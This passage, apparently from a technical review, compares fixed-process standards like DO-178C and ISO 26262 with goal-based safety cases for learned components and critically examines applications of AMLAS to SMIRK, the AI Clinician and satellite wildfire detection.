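The study covers one system, and the comparison is qualitative. It shows that a safety case can include reasons that DO-178C leaves out, but it provides no evidence that the brakes would be safer. To test that, researchers could plant faults in several systems, give half of the assessors a safety case and the other half the DO-178C documents, and count the faults each group finds.

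The brake software was also written by hand, and much of what DO-178C adds at the higher levels would have little value for a learned component. A typical neural network performs the same additions and multiplications on every image, so a few images might satisfy MC/DC without showing whether the network can recognise a stop sign. The low-level review would not apply either, because a network has no written low-level requirements. The point about rationale applies better to learned components, because a developer can explain why a test suits a claim whether a programmer or a training run produced the software.

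### The case for a fixed process

Aviation adopted detailed objectives after trying a looser standard. According to Rushby's history, the first DO-178, in 1982, was written at a "conceptual" level, and developers complied by meeting its intent. After the 1985 revision, developers and regulators often argued over which documents a project had to submit, and agencies could give different answers. One aim of the next version, DO-178B, was to make the industry less dependent on the few experts who knew what regulators would accept. Developers of safety cases could easily face the same difficulties.

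A standard also pools more experience than one company has. The committee behind DO-178C worked from 2005 to 2011, and Rushby thinks intense scrutiny in committee may be one reason such guidelines work. He worries that a safety case written for a single system may be read only by its developers and the regulator. That would leave few people to notice a bad assumption.

Rushby describes an earlier success for shared rules. In Britain, boiler explosions fell from 561 in 1866–75 to 317 in 1886–95, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though factories were using much higher pressures. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology, including drilled rather than punched rivet holes. But accidents also fell under goal-based regulation. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations, and reportable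 accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. Neither example has a control group, and other improvements could explain much of both declines.

Fixed objectives also protect the public from weak developers. A company with little experience might honestly believe that a few demonstration flights are enough, or write a persuasive argument for skipping an expensive test. Under DO-178C, a developer of Level A software has to achieve MC/DC, however persuasive its argument for skipping it. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. If each company could argue for its own level of testing, many would presumably argue for less.

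The main objection is that a good process does not guarantee a good product. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, note that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours, far short of aviation's target of one in a billion. Standards cover the difference by requiring a more rigorous process, yet DO-178B stated that reaching a software level does not establish a failure rate. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly concede that a rigorous process makes test reports and proofs more trustworthy, but they want a further argument that this evidence is enough for the particular function, such as braking.

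Some critics instead favor detailed standards for each domain, which for braking software would mean a stricter standard about brakes. The slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* point out that traditional engineers also follow highly prescriptive standards, but these specify the properties of the product and sometimes the exact method of analysis. Software standards are generic and mostly concern the process.

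### Writing out the argument in DO-178C

DO-178C presumably rests on some argument, since its committee had reasons for what it included. Holloway and Graydon set out to reconstruct that argument in GSN. They kept to the wording of the guideline, avoided guessing, and waited until the argument was complete before judging it.

For Level D, the main claim is "Software performs its intended function at acceptable level of safety". It depends on the narrower claims that the high-level requirements faithfully develop the aircraft system's requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. The argument assumes that the system's requirements are right. A separate confidence argument covers planning, checks on the verification itself, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Everything that Level A adds to Level B belongs in this confidence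 argument and is meant to justify more trust in the same basic claims.

When Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons behind individual steps, they often found none. For Level D, a developer must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that they comply with and are traceable to the system requirements. Neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why this is sufficient, so the reconstructed argument contains only an assertion that it is. Test coverage is one of the few areas where the documents give reasons.

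Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the committee was instructed to write a rationale for every objective, partly to help settle debates about the text. The committee finished the rationale too late for that and put it in the companion document, DO-248C. Pothon says that the rationale covers each objective, which seems to conflict with what Holloway and Graydon found. Both could be right, because a document can explain why a review is useful without explaining why that review and two others are enough.

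Holloway and Graydon's account of the committee helps explain the delay. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but much less about why, and least of all about why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this disagreement contributes to the differences developers report between assessors. If so, a fixed list lets developers predict which documents they must produce, but not always how assessors will judge them.

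Rushby was more willing to guess. He examined the seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements and started from the claim that these requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Two objectives support this claim directly, by checking that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing is superfluous. He treated the other five mainly as ways to increase confidence. In the process, he noticed that the title of the traceability objective describes tracing from the high-level requirements back to the system requirements, while its explanation describes the reverse. A developer who followed the explanation might never look for superfluous functions.

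One of the five objectives concerns whether the requirements are compatible with the computer that will run the software. Rushby explains it with a Space Shuttle project in which engineers wanted a better way to choose which three small jets should fire to turn the spacecraft. The requirements called for a calculation with three nested loops, and after many months the team discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not complete it in the few milliseconds available. This example is a good reason to have the objective, but DO-178C applies it only at Levels A and B, and a Level C program could have the same problem. Without a stated reason, a developer cannot tell whether the committee considered that.

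Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction is useful partly because it is about safety. The MITRE Corporation had earlier converted DO-178B, chapter by chapter, into an argument whose main claim was only that developers had taken the document's considerations into account. Researchers at York and the British company QinetiQ had the narrower aim of showing when another technique, such as mathematical proof, could replace testing. DO-178C lets developers propose alternative methods if they justify them, and it names an assurance case as one way to do so. But it is hard to show that a new method does the same job as an old one if nobody has recorded the old one's purpose.

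In 2018, the FAA was drafting a short set of "overarching properties" as an optional alternative route to approval, and was using assurance cases to explore how to evaluate them. Engineers elsewhere already combine standards with assurance cases. Where safety depends on software, the British nuclear regulator's principles, quoted in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, call for both compliance with appropriate standards and a safety case. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to the car industry's main functional-safety standard.

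Rushby wants future editions of DO-178C to take this form too, as a template that a committee has examined and that each developer adapts. Developers would keep much of the predictability of a fixed list, and assessors could see the reason for each item. But to write the template, the committee would have to settle the disagreements about those reasons, which DO-178C could leave open.

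## Standards written for learned components

Committees that write standards for learned components have no safety record like the one behind DO-178C to draw on. They start from rules designed for hand-written code, many of which make little sense for a neural network.

### Where the older rules fail

Older standards for cars and aircraft generally follow a V-shaped sequence. Engineers work down the left side of the V, writing requirements for the system, dividing it into parts and specifying each part in more detail until a programmer can write the code. Testers then work up the right side, checking each unit of code against its specification, then the units together, and finally the whole system. The sequence works best when each level is complete and stable before the next one begins.

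*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how a learned component fits into this car safety standard, which puts each hazard in a risk class from A to D. The 2011 edition lists 75 software techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one for each class. For example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate components do the same job, only for class D.

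The researchers checked whether developers could use the 34 techniques for single units of software on a trained model.

| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies as written | Injecting faults | Testers can break connections in the network or change its weights at random |
| Needs adapting | Walking through the code with colleagues | People cannot follow a network by reading its weights |
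| Does not apply | A ban on using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has no equivalent |

About 40% of the techniques (about 14) did not apply at all. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did apply as written were for the lower risk classes, so developers got the least help where failures matter most. But the count treats all techniques as equally important, so it does not measure how much assurance a developer would lose.

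Code coverage is as uninformative about a network here as under DO-178C. If a team trained a second copy of the stop-sign detector on the same pictures with shuffled labels, the same tests would give nearly the same coverage for both copies, although the second could not recognise a stop sign.

A more basic difficulty is that data replace the detailed specification on the left side of the V. Salay and colleagues argue that "identify pedestrians" is a good requirement for the component, and that engineers can trace it to a hazard. But it may be impossible to write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, since people learn such categories partly from examples. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring partial specifications where possible. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would let the software discard some false detections.

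ISO 26262 also defined hazards as the result of malfunctions. A driver who stops watching the road because the steering system works so well is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition that included such cases. They also advised against encouraging end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because assessors would have no stable parts to examine separately.

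To fix the list of techniques, they proposed requiring the purpose of each technique and letting developers choose how to achieve it. The ban on reusing variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted ways of making the design clearer. This would accommodate learned components, but developers would have to explain why their chosen method serves the purpose. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every requirement in the software part of the standard for supervised learning and proposed new ones to fill the gaps. It described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "still in its infancy".

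### What the newer documents fix and leave open

Several bodies have since written documents specifically for AI or autonomous systems. These documents mostly avoid long lists of techniques, but they differ in how much choice they leave to the developer.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its framework includes safety requirements, data quality, design safeguards, testing and evidence for an assurance argument. It describes properties a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but the manufacturer has to make the argument. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form for urgent needs, rather than as an international standard. On 10 February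 2026, ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised", so manufacturers can use it now but can expect changes.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product. It provides long lists of topics for the safety case to address, including machine learning, but prescribes no particular design process or test method and sets no pass mark for performance. UL published the third edition in 2023.

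In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TR 5469, a technical report for industry in general that sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional-safety standards to the first class. Those standards are not enough for the second, but developers can find other methods that provide the necessary properties. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third. The report contains guidance rather than requirements, and the two bodies began work on a specification, TS 22440, to take the subject further.

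EASA, the European aviation regulator, sets objectives for what it calls learning assurance in a concept paper, currently at Issue 02 (2024). Applicants must verify the trained model against its requirements, check its stability and robustness, and verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. EASA adjusts the objectives in proportion to the risk. It also extends the V-shaped development process into a W by adding phases for training the model and verifying what it has learned.

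EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present. Separately, EASA's first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on this proposal closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

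The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, a US engineering body, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its standard will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft and hoped to publish in June 2026. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

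The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first edition of the standard that covers only supervised learning and models that stop learning before release. It excludes functions above Level C, which are those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That holds only if somebody has chosen the right measure. In the AMLAS example, a detector could reach the required average precision and still miss too many stop signs.

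The table compares the four documents that set requirements or objectives.

| Document | Activities it fixes | Reasons the developer must give | Repeated development | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set requirements, manage data, design safeguards, verify and validate | An argument that no unreasonable risk remains | One framework covers all phases | The framework includes deployment |
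| UL 4600 | Write a safety case and have it independently assessed | An argument for the whole product | The developer chooses the process | Update the safety case and monitor safety performance indicators |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Meet the learning-assurance objectives | How the evidence meets each objective | A W-shaped sequence with its own training phase | Record data in service for continuing safety assessment |
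| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Meet objectives that vary with the effect of a failure | How the evidence meets each objective | Training takes place offline, before release | The model cannot learn in service, so a retrained model is new software |

None of the four sets a general limit on how often a model may be wrong, so each developer still has to justify one.

### An aviation example: checking every input

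In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center matched EASA's objectives with reasons for a simple learned system. They used two open-source prototypes that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending.

Such advice normally comes from a lookup table, which stores the best action for each situation. For the real collision-avoidance system behind the prototypes, even a much reduced table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes. Engineers have therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. The networks use much less memory but sometimes give the wrong advice.

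A Safety Net corrects those mistakes in four steps:

1. The team divides the inputs into a grid. For turns, the grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points.
2. It runs the network at every point and compares the advice with the original table.
3. It stores every point where the network is wrong, with the correct advice, in a small table of exceptions.
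4. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and checks the exceptions first. It uses the network only if the point is not there.

The system for turns has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft are closest. Together they gave the right advice at 99.65% of about 2.15 million points, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions. The networks and exceptions took up less than 5 megabytes. The system for climbing and descending has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each. They gave the right advice at 97.77% of those points, and the system took up about 223 megabytes, nearly all of it exceptions.

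The table gives five of the EASA objectives that Christensen and colleagues address, with their rationale in brief. The last column adds what each rationale depends on.

| EASA objective | Rationale | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: provide "quantifiable generalization bounds" | After correction, the system makes no errors at any grid point | Rounding to the grid is safe |
| LM-10: verify the model against its requirements | The requirement is to match the original table, and the team compared every point | The original table gives safe advice |
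| LM-12: verify stability across the operating domain | The check includes all the edges and corners of the grid | The grid is fine enough |
| LM-13: verify robustness in adverse conditions | Software can easily detect inputs outside the grid's limits | Another part of the system handles those inputs, and readings within the limits are accurate |
| LM-16: confirm that verification is complete | The team can count the points | The grid covers the whole operating domain |

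The first objective is about generalisation, or how well a model performs on inputs it was not trained on. Normally a developer can only estimate this, and the mathematical bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful. Here the software gives the network only inputs that the team has checked.

For the same reason, Christensen and colleagues used all the data for both training and testing. Separate test data is meant to show how a model handles new inputs, and this system has none. Under a fixed rule that test data must be separate, reusing the data would be a serious fault, but an assessor who knows the reason for the rule can see that it does not apply here.

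The exhaustive check also suits a network that developers often retrain. At the speeds measured on the researchers' workstation, checking every point would take less than a minute for turns and about half an hour for climbs and descents. Training took 77 and 269 hours, respectively. After retraining, the team could rerun the check and replace the exceptions, but the rationale for each objective would stay the same.

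However, the guarantee covers only the grid. Bearings are nine degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 15,000 feet shifts it sideways by almost 1,200 feet. The original system reduces this problem by interpolating between neighbouring points. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, used mathematical proof to check whole regions between the points. Christensen and colleagues leave covering these regions in their own system to future work.

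The prototype also simplifies the task by fixing both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the real standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the real system would have about 1.2 billion points to check for each network that advises on turns. Checking that many is feasible, but if the network were wrong as often as in the prototype, its exceptions would take about 880 megabytes in the present format. A more compact format would reduce this. The researchers describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

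EASA's proposed Issue 03 renumbered the objectives and split LM-04 into two parts, one for limits the developer predicts in advance and one for limits checked afterwards. The exhaustive check satisfies only the second part, and Christensen and colleagues accept that statistical limits are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks. Because they had recorded a rationale for each objective, they could see which parts of their argument carried over to the new version.

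### Why this does not work for a camera

A camera can produce far too many different images to check them all. Even a 10 by 10 image whose pixels are each black or white can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. Checking them at 20 microseconds each would take about 800 million billion years.

The other problem is that nobody has a table of correct answers for images, and a faster computer would not supply one. The collision-avoidance table gives the required advice at every grid point. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a pedestrian as "an emergent phenomenon", because the concept is not present in individual pixel values and engineers cannot easily deduce it from them. To build a table for images, people would have to label every possible image, including many on which they would disagree.

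Rounding would also fail for images. Aircraft positions that are numerically close usually call for similar advice, but images with similar pixel values may differ in an important way. A distant stop sign occupies only a few pixels, so pictures with and without it could be almost identical numerically.

The 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage in the AMLAS example are not comparable to the aviation grid, because each grid point is a single input, while a combination such as "light rain, normal light, no damage" describes an enormous number of pictures. A team can test only a sample of those pictures.

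Developers could still use an exhaustive check elsewhere in the same car. If a small network used speed, distance and road slope to decide when to brake, they could check it on a grid of those inputs. They would then know that the braking decision was correct at every grid point, provided the detector had found the sign and measured its distance correctly.

### A V-model with loops

Since a team cannot check a camera system exhaustively, it keeps collecting data and retraining. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to fit this cycle into a standard process. Their "iterative data-based V-model", which draws on three existing processes, keeps the sequence of specification, development and testing, but lets a team repeat it and defines the use of real and synthetic data.

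The first, from the German research project VVM, stays closest to the traditional V-model. Engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and use them for both design and testing. They develop the safety argument alongside the V-model, which helps them trace requirements from the design to the tests.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, puts more emphasis on what happens after release. Each of its cycles resembles two Vs, one for the development process and one for the car. Before release, the company predicts the car's safety from simulation and road tests. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with actual performance and revises the argument and evidence. It also checks whether the argument is reasonable and each piece of evidence is credible.

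Tesla's process is the most automated of the three. The company trains a model and runs it in shadow mode in customers' cars. More than 200 automatic triggers flag likely errors, such as inconsistent estimates of another car's speed. Tesla collects those cases, labels them automatically, adds them to its tests, and retrains the model before returning it to shadow mode. Somebody has to argue that the model is safe enough before it can control a car, but Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla provides no information about this. Tesla's system is also end-to-end, a design that Salay and colleagues had advised against encouraging.

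Ullrich and colleagues deliberately leave the safety argument open so different industries can use their model. They say it is not a complete safety process leading to approval, and they only sketch its use for automated driving. Their model makes retraining a normal part of development, which is an improvement on treating every return to an earlier stage as an exception. But a team that retrains still has to do its own change-impact analysis.

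### How far the two approaches have converged

Fixed-process and goal-based standards now have much more in common. The aviation documents set objectives and let developers explain how their evidence meets them. In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800 combines a framework of activities with an assurance argument. Ullrich and colleagues found safety arguments in two of the three industrial processes they examined.

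Engineers can turn parts of a fixed process into an argument. For ISO 26262, Chowdhury and colleagues rewrite each process step as a claim and reverse the order, so that the result of the last step becomes the top claim and earlier steps support it. "Hazard analysis and risk assessment", for example, becomes "Safety goals are verified". This reversal works for 218 of the 349 core requirements (63%). Using their other principles as well, they found no requirement they could not include. But many of the resulting claims only state that the developer has described something "adequately", so someone still has to supply the reasons where the conversion shows they are needed.

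Chowdhury and colleagues do require more when a developer claims that a list, such as a list of hazards, is complete. The developer must explain why the search was thorough enough, what it found and why the people involved were competent. This is close to the confidence arguments described earlier.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier aviation project that first wrote the full argument for a hybrid collision-avoidance system in GSN, then linked its evidence to the objectives of the planned joint standard. With this approach, a developer could give an assessor both the argument and a list showing where it meets each objective.

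The approaches still differ over who decides that the evidence is enough. With the aviation documents, a committee or regulator chooses the set of objectives, and the developer argues that it has met each one but does not normally have to explain why those objectives together make the system safe. Under UL 4600, the developer must make that overall argument, and an independent assessor must judge it. This gives the developer more freedom but less predictability, as in the wheel-braking study.

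ARP6983/ED-324 and UL 4600 also treat high-risk uses differently. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 will exclude functions above Level C, however good the developer's argument. UL 4600 allows a developer to argue that a driverless car is safe, even though a failure could kill people. The aviation limit seems sensible while there is so little experience, but the new standard will offer no help with the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

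## What happened when these methods were applied

Several teams have tried AMLAS on real or simulated systems, and three of them described their work in enough detail to compare.

| | SMIRK | AI Clinician | Wildfire alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Brakes a simulated car to avoid pedestrians | Recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure | Finds wildfires in satellite images |
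| AMLAS work completed | All six stages | Requirements, retraining and evaluation, but no data or deployment stage | All six stages, with deployment only simulated |
| Returns to earlier stages | Several, number not given | One retraining | None reported after the final tests |
| Cost | Two-year project, no hours or money given | Not given | Not given |
| Outside checks | A partner company tested the model | None reported | A second organisation collected the test images |

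All three papers went through journal review, but none reports approval by a regulator or an independent safety assessor.

### SMIRK: braking for pedestrians in a simulator

SMIRK comes from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and complete safety case, which contains all 34 AMLAS artefacts. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators, who ran a workshop for them.

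The team kept the operating domain as simple as possible. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

A radar unit detects anything the car will hit within four seconds. SMIRK then passes the latest camera image to a YOLO detector, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If the detector classifies it as a pedestrian, a second network, the out-of-distribution monitor, checks whether the object resembles the training data. This network was trained to compress and rebuild pictures of pedestrians. It rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the object is not a pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as not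 being in the air.

The team included the monitor because of the hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. If the car brakes for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking, the driver can do almost nothing. The team therefore allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images.

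The numbers are less well justified. The requirement to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres comes from another team's worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests, but did not derive it from a tolerable accident rate.

All the data came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. The team put three in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data. The collection as a whole meets the balance requirement, since its mix of men, women and children roughly matches that of victims in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with extra women for fairness. The development data does not meet the requirement, because the only child is in the verification data and the detector therefore trained on no children.

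An engineering company that had not worked on the model ran the verification, with these results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Images with a false detection within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

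Without the monitor, the detector fails the limit on false detections. Adding the monitor makes SMIRK fail another requirement, as the last row shows, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the monitor meets them all. The written requirement allows no more than 1% of five-image runs to contain more than one miss, but the team tested against a limit of 3% and gave no reason for the change.

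The monitor removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres, but caused 2,762 more misses. About half of the original 330 were pyramids. Most of the others were badly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom the car should have braked anyway. Pedestrians appear in 97% of the images, far more often than on a country road, so these counts do not show whether the trade-off is worthwhile in use.

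About 92% of the extra misses involved one figure, a construction worker, who was the only adult man in the verification data. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. His work clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data, which is what the monitor is meant to detect. This could be serious on a road, because SMIRK permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker. In the system tests, however, the car braked for him in all four scenarios that included him.

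Those tests used 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects, and the team then repeated them with small random changes. The car never braked for the other objects. It braked for every pedestrian but still hit two of them in the original 25 scenarios. It hit one after slowing from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The other was a woman who ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her.

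The second collision deserves more attention than it received. The car and the woman were about a second from colliding, and half a second of hard braking would have slowed the car by roughly 4 metres per second. The team measured no delay between the radar's warning and the decision to brake in any scenario. Any delay must have occurred before the warning or in the brakes, which this measure did not cover.

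It was also the only scenario in which someone came straight towards the car. The 25 scenarios cannot include every pair of values for the varied features, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. Some pairs may not work with certain starting points, but any of the six figures could walk down the middle of the road towards the car.

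Borg and colleagues report other weaknesses. The simulator contains only what somebody scripts, so the detector encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. The team had to add cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. All the shapes also had the same basic radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres, and they recorded the comparison behind that choice.

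They also report that the companies were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, a difficulty that the AMLAS diagrams do not show. The team therefore largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which a manufacturer could hardly do for a car on sale. The public can see each change to the files but often cannot tell which organisation was responsible for it.

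### The AI Clinician: fewer unsafe doses

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, with a reward for patients who survived 90 days. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the system after its developers had published it. Their group included York safety researchers and some of the system's developers.

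No agreed standard exists for treating sepsis, so the clinicians and engineers defined four choices they considered clearly hazardous and counted how often doctors had made them.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
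| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these choices than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure it found by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices in the data. The original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

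Retraining removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous recommendations, a modest improvement for a system that the team calls "safe". The software has access to the measurements that define each situation, so a simple rule could have blocked every maximum dose in the second and fourth rows. The comparison also used the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for separate verification data.

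The doctors' figures are also hard to interpret. Some patients were probably near death and no longer receiving active treatment, and others may have needed unusually high blood pressure because of a brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to estimate how patients would have fared on the recommended doses. They present the work as necessary but insufficient for clinical use.

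The exercise was most useful at the requirements stage. The four situations are specific enough for a reviewer to dispute, whereas "treat sepsis well" is too vague to test. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, machine-learning developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to write the situations.

### The wildfire alert: a limit borrowed from a whole country

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applied all six stages of AMLAS to software for a planned group of eight small satellites. Two York researchers who helped to create AMLAS wrote the paper with two engineers from Craft Prospect, the Glasgow company that developed the system. The software would find fires on board and send a short text alert instead of a picture some 4,000 times larger.

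The verification images gave the most informative result. A separate organisation chose them from places such as New Zealand rainforest, North Dakota farmland and Tokyo. Every urban image failed, with many false detections. Only one other image failed, because the software misplaced the fire. The team had already noted that its training data might label intense heat in cities as fire, so a reader can trace the urban failures to a likely cause. The team recorded cities as a limitation of use instead of correcting the labels and retraining. It planned to use the system in Oregon, which has cities, so somebody would still have to filter out alerts from them.

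The limit on false alerts has a weaker basis. The team wanted to match NASA's existing fire service, which reports about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, 52 of them false. It therefore allowed 52 false alerts a month in Oregon. But Oregon covers less than 3% of the country, so the new system could give far more false alerts there than the service it was supposed to match.

In the final simulation, the software reported 921 fires over Oregon. The team could not compare them with NASA's records because the two satellites had passed at different times, so people judged the images by eye. They counted no false alerts under the most generous of three sets of rules, 27 under a moderate set, and 96 under a strict one. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the system met the limit of 52 under the first two sets and "marginally missed" it under the third.

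The limit is for a month, however, and the paper's wording implies that the 921 detections came from a single satellite pass. If so, two such passes would break the limit even under the moderate rules. The false alert rate was also higher than that of NASA's service, at about 3% (27 of 921) compared with 1%. The system did much better on missed fires. Even under the strict rules it missed fewer than 1%, and the requirement allowed 5%.

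The University of York's publicity for this work includes its *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* page, which reports a demonstration in "a realistic mission simulator". This agrees with the paper. An article by York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme calls the work the first safety case for a machine-learned wildfire alert. The paper claims more broadly that it is the first detailed, structured safety case for any machine-learned component, but SMIRK's safety case had appeared in 2022.

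### Ninety headings for a self-driving car

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies Assurance 2.0 to a whole vehicle with end-to-end driving software. Six of its seven authors work at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, which develops such software. They argue that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to divide up a safety case, so a team can leave out a topic without noticing.

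Their answer is a template with three levels. The first divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release. The second divides these into 15 activities, such as test planning and incident handling. The third gives each activity six headings adapted from factory quality control: people, tools, methods, materials, organisation and measurement. For a learned component, the materials include its data sets. Engineers fill in the resulting 90 headings on spreadsheets, and software can draw the diagrams from these.

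A team that uses the template is unlikely to forget to consider whether its testers were qualified. It could still miss a hazard, because the headings cover how people work rather than what the car might do. Near the top, the argument replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with a claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side-claim that these requirements are complete and correct. The argument depends almost entirely on that side-claim, which a team could not prove by filling in 90 headings well.

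The template also puts building components under requirements rather than in a separate phase. That may suit hand-written code, where the requirements describe in detail what the programmer should write. With an end-to-end network, most of the important choices are about data and training, and AMLAS has a separate stage for each.

### Defence and health services

Official bodies have started to use AMLAS in their guidance. Paterson and colleagues list a healthcare supplement from the English National Health Service and a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These documents are evidence of interest from organisations that buy or approve machine-learned systems, but they don't establish that projects following them became safer.

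A newer defence example is *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference talk by a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales UK. It concerned software that interprets images from naval cameras. According to the programme for 14 April, the talk covered aligning the company's assurance with AMLAS, tightening that assurance as people hand over more control to the system, and methods for finding hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but in unsuitable conditions. The programme lists topics but no results, so for now it shows only that a large supplier has taken up AMLAS.

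The prostate-cancer software described earlier is still the strongest health example, because hospitals were using it with real patients.

### What practitioners said

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people with six to 25 years' experience in aviation, railways, cars and medical devices. Two were assessors from an American federal agency. The study concerned safety-critical software in general, not learned components.

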